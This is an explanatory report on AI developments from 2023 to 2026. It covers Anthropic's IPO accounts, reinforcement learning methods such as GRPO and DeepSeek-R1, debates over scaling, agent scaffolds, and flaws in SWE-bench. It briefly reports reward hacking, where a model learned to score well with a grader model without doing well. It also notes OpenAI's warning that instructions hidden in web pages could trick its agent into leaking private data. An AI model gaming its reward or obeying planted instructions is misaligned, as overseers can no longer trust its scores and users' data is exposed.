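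OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a base model as large as GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI, this would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare while competitors were releasing models every few months. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because the later stages of training would soon need as much compute as the first. GPT-5 is a reason not to infer a model's abilities from its training compute. OpenAI's total spending on computing kept rising even though GPT-5's training run was smaller.

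### Revenue and losses

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus contains audited accounts for 2023 to 2025. Most earlier figures were leaks and estimates. The revenue and losses below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the non-cash charges come from Hindustan Times. Operating costs are revenue plus operating loss.

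| Anthropic, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 41 | 386 | 4,585 |
| Operating costs | 592 | 3,366 | 12,645 |
| Operating loss | 551 | 2,980 | 8,060 |
| Non-cash charge on notes and similar | about 1,000 | 5,400 | 34,300 |
| Net loss | 1,531 | 8,309 | 41,965 |

Most of the net loss is the non-cash charge for Anthropic's rising valuation, which went from $61.5 billion in its March 2025 funding round to $183 billion in its September round. Without the charge, the 2025 net loss would be about $7.7 billion. That year's operating loss includes $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries, a cost that should not recur every year.

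Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on it in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That spending alone was 1.6 times the company's revenue.

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its figures still come from press reports. CNBC reported in September 2024 that the company expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing bill for the year, $7 billion, is nearly twice that revenue. Anthropic also spent far more on computing in 2024 than its customers paid it.

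The argument for tolerating such losses is that they come from growth. A developer has to order computing capacity long before selling it, and Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a company grows tenfold a year, this year's revenue has to cover the cost of computing meant for next year's sales. If growth is the only cause of the losses, revenue should catch up once the capacity is in use, and at Anthropic it has started to. Revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

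As late as the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept only 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. After partner fees and marketing it kept 2 cents, which left almost nothing to pay for research. Critics who said in mid-2025 that the business did not cover its costs were right at the time. A year later Anthropic kept 85 cents, or 66 after fees and marketing. Part of that rise may have come from demand exceeding Anthropic's computing capacity, which meant it paid for few idle computers.

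Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that was due to go to the company itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is nearly seven times its combined operating losses for 2023 to 2025.

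The computing contracts have grown too. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the machines arrive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so revenue must grow by more than half just to cover those five contracts. Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and many large customers have no long-term contract and can leave whenever a rival's model is better or cheaper.

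## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: training models to reason in many steps

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most important technique in the later stages of training, and GPT-5 relied heavily on it. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI first showed how much RL could improve a language model when it announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method when it released R1 four months later.

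### Chain of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces. If it has to answer a ten-step problem immediately, it must do all ten steps in the computation for the first token of the answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did much better when the prompt contained worked examples, or simply the words "Let's think step by step". These prompts lead the model to write out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input for the next.

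Taking a majority vote over many attempts helps further. Voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts (Stanford lecture slides, 2026).

Prompting only brings out habits a model learned from its training text. People writing up a solution usually leave out false starts and checks, so the text contains few examples of someone noticing an error halfway through and starting again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the model, describes this as a drawback of training on human-written solutions.

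RL on whole attempts avoids the need for such examples. The model writes an attempt, up to a length limit, and a program checks only the final answer. Training makes everything in the attempt, including the plan, the dead end and the correction, more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. A single attempt doesn't show which steps helped. But over millions of attempts, a useful habit such as substituting the answer back into the equation appears more often in successes than in failures, so it becomes more common. A useless habit appears equally often in both, so the adjustments roughly cancel out.

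OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as searching for a solution within a single chain of thought, without a separate search program. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, so DeepSeek's paper is the better source for the details.

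### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the model makes four attempts at a maths question and only the first is right, so that the checking program gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above it, and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

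standard deviation = √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433

advantage of the right attempt = 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of each wrong attempt = −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The training software then changes the weights slightly to make the right attempt more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on a convention. Some programs divide by three instead of four when calculating the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

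A large change based on a few attempts could damage the model, so GRPO limits how far each update can go. For each attempt it calculates

ratio = probability under the updated model / probability under the model that wrote it

and then adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. For R1-Zero, an experimental model it trained before R1, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

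An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second neural network to predict how well a partial attempt will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its predictions are hard to get right when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so it doesn't need the second network.

If all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of producing a success in a group of 16. GRPO therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

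Dividing by the standard deviation also gives unusual results more weight. A single success in 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87, whereas each of eight successes has +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but notes that removing the division would give less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which may be the ones most worth learning from. The choice seems to matter little in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried three versions, one without the division, and found similar performance.

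### The R1-Zero experiment

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without first showing it any human-written reasoning. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer.

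DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% before RL to 77.9% afterwards, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

| AIME 2024 accuracy, % | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 13 |
| o1-preview | 45 | 57 |
| o1 | 74 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, before RL | 16 | – |
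| R1-Zero | 78 | 87 |
| R1 | 80 | – |

OpenAI took its votes over 64 attempts. Its announcement also lists GPT-4o's score as 12%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The R1-Zero result is clearer evidence for reinforcement learning because it compares one model before and after training, while GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In one example, the model stopped partway through its algebra and went back to check the problem from the start. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged without instruction, but the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written. The training algorithm, GRPO, may also account for some of the extra length.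 *OR Else* cites research on a variant, Dr. GRPO, which found that standard GRPO can favour longer answers.

Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage at 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used for the base model's first stage of training. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, it would have cost about $200,000.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then used RL. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with more RL. Training on the readable examples reduced the AIME score to 59.0%, and the RL that followed brought it back to 74.0%. R1 scored only slightly higher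 than R1-Zero on AIME, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 87.6% compared with 24.7%.

### Accuracy, training compute and thinking time

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy. One plots it against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer, which OpenAI calls thinking time. Compute is on a logarithmic scale in both, and the points lie close to a straight line:

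accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b, to accuracy. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Inference-time scaling uses more compute to get better answers from a trained model, by having it write a longer chain of thought or make more attempts. For o1, choosing the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised AIME accuracy from 74% to 93%. In the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points when a selection program picked its 50 permitted submissions. Random picks would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so the model could often write a good program but could not reliably identify it.

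Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slopes of the two charts. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each factor of ten. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, concludes that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match what thinking time achieves with 100 times more. (The 33% and 66% readings on their own would imply about 4,000 times, but he treats the slope as exactly half.)

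A chart that OpenAI released with o3, o1's successor, supports his estimate. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across the two models. Khatri and colleagues report that o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1.

RL and thinking time also depend on each other, because RL makes long chains of thought useful. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7. RL improved the answers somewhat when the chains of thought were the same length, but most of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer. The developer pays for RL once, but the longer chains add to the cost of every run.

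### Tasks that a program cannot check

The gains from o1 were uneven. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. It also scored only modestly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*.

RL favours verifiable tasks because it needs a score for millions of attempts. A program can compare a number with the known answer, or run code against tests, with little computation. People cannot grade 5.3 million essays. A second model can, but the model in training may learn to score well without writing well, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained too long on a second model's scores, and used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It did little RL on software engineering because the results, though verifiable, took too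 long to check, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks.

Since then, researchers have tried to widen the range of tasks that software can score. *RLVE* (2025) uses programs that generate problems, check the answers and adjust the difficulty to the model. Training on these problems worked better than training for the same number of steps on an existing set of maths problems that cost about $138,000 to build. For travel planning, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a second model to turn each written itinerary into structured data, which a program then checks against requirements such as the traveller's constraints.

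Research reports are harder to score because there is no single right answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores them against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. After 140 training steps, its agent matched the average benchmark score of DR Tulu, an earlier system trained for 1,900 steps. The whole project cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu. Training for much longer on the same 9,000 examples brought no further gain and sometimes made the agent worse.

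Developers also pay for more detailed grading of tasks that already have tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that judges how an agent behaved as well as whether its code passed. The grader accounted for 12.7%, or about $330,000, of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on RL for its larger model. Because such graders are models, they are still vulnerable to the reward hacking that DeepSeek encountered.

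Training a model on verifiable tasks does not reliably improve it at other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

### New abilities or better odds

RL might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model use its existing ways more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

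1 − (1 − p)^k

The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for 25 hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

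A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 90%, but lowers it on another from 1% to 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt across the two problems rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model can solve only one.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their tests. One exception was BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, where RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In about 13% of its answers, the RL-trained model also used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 attempts could easily miss a rare one. Both studies used open models much smaller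 than o3 or R1, so their results don't show what RL does in frontier models.

Raising the odds of getting each step right may be enough to make agents much better at long tasks. An agent that must get 50 steps right finishes about 8% of the time if it has a 95% chance at each step, and about 61% of the time if it has a 99% chance. This calculation leaves out the agent's ability to notice and repair mistakes, which RL also seems to improve.

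### Whether RL gave a one-time boost

The strongest argument that the gains will slow is that each one will require a larger increase in total training compute. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. A tenfold increase in RL, from 1% to 10% of the first stage's compute, raises the total by just 9%. The next tenfold increase makes RL as large as the first stage and nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. On the straight line in OpenAI's chart, each of these tenfold increases produces the same gain in accuracy.

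xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the point where RL used as much compute as the first stage. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In October 2025 he expected one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended, and a later version of his paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two".

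Ord also calculates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. This figure is much less certain because it combines his reading of the o1 charts with a rough exchange rate between training and inference compute, and one of the two sources for that rate is a study of board games.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable part of computing budgets, but it treats the earlier gains as lasting. If the length of task that agents can finish doubled every three and a half months for two years and then returned to doubling every seven, agents would still handle tasks about ten times longer than on the old trend.

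Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's reasoning but doubts his numbers, because the original o1 charts had few points and no figures on the compute axis, and because later RL methods may achieve more per dollar. If a better method doubled the slope of the RL line, a gain that took 10,000 times more compute would take only 100 times more.

The study by Khatri and colleagues suggests that improvements of this kind are possible. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods and fitted the success rate R to a curve that eventually levels off:

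R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is compute and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many popular adjustments changed only the speed of improvement, but some raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher one. A particular method can therefore reach its ceiling when RL as a whole has not. Most of these experiments, however, used a small model and only maths problems.

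Epoch AI also argues that long chains of thought do not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. This makes last year's abilities cheaper, but it does not make the next improvement at the frontier cheap.

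Developers reported in 2026 that RL was still improving their models. In April, Meta reported that the success rate of its model Muse Spark on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its training system for the same steady improvement over thousands of steps. In August, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, for which it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

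These reports are evidence against RL having already hit a ceiling, but they are consistent with Ord's argument, because he assumes the same straight line and is concerned with the cost of following it. A ceiling is also hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line and a levelling-off curve fitted the first 200 steps of their training runs almost equally well. When they continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to level off.

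## From AutoGPT to Claude Code: giving models tools and longer runs

Developers began building scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, in early 2023, more than a year before o1.

### Agent products from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT as free software, and it became the first agent to reach a wide audience. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, such as searching the web or editing a file. It could also save notes and start more copies of the model for subtasks, so most of the parts of a 2025 agent existed within weeks of GPT-4's release.

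AutoGPT rarely finished anything substantial. It repeated searches, lost track of what it had done and split goals into ever more subtasks. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so early results soon dropped out of the prompt. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 mainly to continue text and answer questions, which prepared it poorly for choosing actions late in a long sequence. Failed runs were also expensive, since 50 calls with a full prompt cost about $12 at three cents per thousand input tokens.

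In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, editor and browser on a remote machine. A few weeks later researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which showed how much the design of the tools mattered. Its editor rejected changes that broke the code's syntax, so the model received the error immediately instead of many steps later. Devin fixed 13.9% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, and SWE-agent fixed 12.5% of the full set. Neither could reliably recognise when an approach was not going to work. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks that the research company Answer.AI gave it. In one of the failures, it spent more than a day attempting something that the hosting service did not support.

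Coding agents work through text commands, which many everyday programs do not accept. In October 2024 Anthropic released "computer use", in which Claude receives a screenshot and outputs a mouse movement, a click or some typing. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 72%. Scrolling and dragging often went wrong, and the model missed anything that appeared between two screenshots. Less than a year later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. However, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because models misread what is on the screen.

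OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, offered the same method to consumers through a browser on OpenAI's own machines. It could use only that browser and handed control back to the user for logins and payments. ChatGPT agent, released in July, added a command line, so it could collect figures from websites, analyse them with code, and produce spreadsheets and slides. It still asked for permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI warned that instructions hidden in a web page might trick it into leaking private data.

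Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, runs in a programmer's terminal with access to the project's files and tests. A failing test shows within seconds that a change was wrong, while a browser agent seldom gets such a clear signal. Claude Code had no built-in way to return a project to an earlier state until September 2025, when Anthropic added checkpoints, which are saved copies that a user can restore.

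### What makes longer runs possible

AutoGPT had to extract its commands from GPT-4's ordinary text, and a badly formatted reply could stop a run. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to output tool requests in a fixed format, and other developers did the same. Newer models can also request several tools at once. One of Anthropic's customers reported that Sonnet 4.5 often ran several commands in parallel, which fits more work into each context window.

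Summarising keeps the prompt short but can lose instructions. Along with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released two other ways of saving space. Context editing deletes old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent no longer needs. A memory tool lets the model write notes to files outside the context window and read them back later. A coding agent might note its plan, the steps it has finished and the command that runs the tests, so that a new session can start from there. In their survey *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write that Codex and Claude Code can support work that lasts several days and many sessions, given suitable software to coordinate it. Notes also preserve mistakes, because a later session will probably rely on them without checking.

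Testing its own code helps a model because the test results are evidence from outside the model. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that asking a model to correct its own reasoning without outside evidence does not reliably improve it. Cognition said that Sonnet 4.5's skill at testing its own code let Devin run longer.

The evidence helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study covered only failures, its figures do not show how often agents recover.

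A sub-agent is a second copy of a model that takes on part of a task in its own context window and returns a short result. If it reads 50 files to find one function, the main agent's prompt grows by only a few lines. But using a sub-agent adds a handover. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, all from systems with several agents, the original error arose while the system was dividing up the work.

Checkpoints have limits too. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. A checkpoint also can't undo a message or payment that the agent has already sent.

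### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

p^n

At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give H, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s:

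H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would therefore take it from 69 steps to 138, although the improvement would barely show on a test of short questions.

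The formula does not account for recovery. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%, although the repairs add some steps. A coding agent can fix a typo in a minute if a test catches it, but it may be unable to restore a deleted database. The errors that matter are therefore those the agent fails to catch or cannot undo.

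Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy at the start was well above that.

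Part of the decline came from the growing prompt, and part from the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in those large models, because the likeliest continuation of a text full of errors is more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning.

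Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But the software also removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, which may have prevented the effect. Deleting the history helped the other models as well, which supports the use of context editing.

A further test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, which does write it out, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps. GPT-5 reached 2,176, which by the formula means it made about one error in 10,000 steps.

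Addition is much simpler than the work people want agents to do. GPT-5's list was five times as long as Sonnet 4's, but its time horizon was only twice as long (137 minutes against 68, according to METR figures quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*). The test also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. It shows that long tasks require careful execution, and that a model can fail a task it understands.

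### Where agents fail in HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduced HORIZON in 2026, a benchmark that tests agents on realistic tasks of increasing length. The paper draws on more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It lengthens database and operating-system tasks mainly by adding necessary steps, such as an extra filter or a permission check, and website and robot tasks mainly by joining separate tasks together.

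Success fell sharply in all four settings once tasks passed a certain length. Web agents' success rate collapsed after very small extensions and robot tasks declined steeply from the start, while database and operating-system agents held up for longer. Some of the decline would occur even if length itself caused no difficulty, since an agent that succeeds at 60% of single tasks will complete three unrelated ones in a row only 22% of the time. The database and operating-system results are more informative about the effect of length because success held steady and then dropped suddenly, whereas a constant error rate would cause the largest losses at the beginning.

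The paper sorts failures into seven types: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, poor planning, false assumptions, accumulated mistakes, running out of memory, and "catastrophic forgetting". In catastrophic forgetting, an instruction is still in the prompt but no longer affects what the agent does. In one example, a shopping agent sets a filter for new goods but, after a long series of pages, puts a refurbished item in the basket, an error that a larger context window would not have prevented.

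Planning and memory failures become more common as tasks grow, and the paper concludes that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Its evidence for this is thin. The main comparison, between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, cannot show how much a stronger model would help. The failures were also classified by an AI model. It agreed closely with one human expert on 40 runs, but two human experts agreed less closely with each other, so the failure types are not clearly separated.

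### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair existing software. The original set has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including 850 from Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). For each problem, the model receives a written report of a fault and the code as it was before a person fixed it, and it outputs a change to the code. The change must then pass all of a set of automated tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the change has not broken anything else.

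| Date | System | Problem set | Solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Full | 1.96 |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Full | 12.5 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 77.2 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9 |

The rise from 2% to 81% exaggerates how much the models improved. Claude 2 wrote its fix in one go, using files picked out by a search program, rather than working as an agent. The problems also changed. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 with clearer descriptions and fairer tests. Developers also choose the scaffolds behind the scores they report. Willison welcomed the official leaderboard's new run in February 2026 because it used the same small agent for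 every model and the companies had not reported the results themselves.

That month OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests depended on details that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

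About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, barely above Opus 4.5's 80.9%, so by late 2025 the benchmark could measure little further progress.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. SWE-bench uses public code, which AI developers collect for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that came from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce human-written fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores.

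OpenAI had a competitive reason to abandon a test on which Anthropic held the record, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. The early gains on SWE-bench are too large for faulty tests or memorised answers to explain, since both problems existed from the start and GPT-4-era models still scored very low. The last few points gained in 2025 are weak evidence of which model was better. A project's maintainers might also reject a fix that passes every test.

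### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 work for 30 hours?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and said it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The company told Fortune (2025) that the model had built an entire application in that time, whereas its predecessor Opus 4 could work alone for only seven hours. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, summarising a report in The Verge, describes the application as a workplace chat program of about 11,000 lines.

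The Decoder reported that the 30-hour figure comes from Anthropic's internal tests, and no outside group measured it. The announcement did not include the code, a log of the run or the number of attempts. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, noted that the company gave no specific details about the tasks. A customer quoted in the announcement also mentioned more than 30 hours of autonomous coding, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote. The seven-hour figure is a poor baseline because it came from a different job, in which the Japanese company Rakuten had Opus 4 restructure existing code.

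The claim has since been repeated without its qualifications. In 2026 Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used it as a marker of two years of progress and added that no human had stepped in, although Anthropic had told Fortune that there was "minimal oversight".

Assuming roughly ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, a model could write 11,000 lines in under 40 minutes. The rest of the 30 hours must have gone on reasoning, testing, rewriting or waiting, but Anthropic did not publish the proportions. The run is good evidence that an agent can recover from mistakes over a long period if most of that time went on testing and repair, but its length means very little if the agent was mostly waiting for slow tools.

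Run time also rises when an agent is slow or stuck. A participant in the tdko thread pointed out that anyone could make an old model "work" for 30 hours by limiting how fast it produces text, and Devin lost a day to an impossible task.

The same thread put METR's estimate of Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes, about a sixteenth of 30 hours. Both figures can be right, because METR's is based on how long tasks take people, while Anthropic's is how long the model ran in a run that went well. A person might need weeks to write 11,000 lines, so the chat program may well have been a longer task than anything in METR's tests. But the model had many public examples of chat programs to learn from, and Anthropic did not say what standard the program had to meet or how many similar runs had failed.

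## METR's measure of the length of task an agent can finish

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. METR expresses time horizons in human working time, and investors study its chart of them for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

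### The 170 tasks and the people who did them

Kwa and colleagues published the method in March 2025. They combined 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, supplied 97. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions", which are single steps of one to 30 seconds, short enough to measure models from before 2023.

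| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
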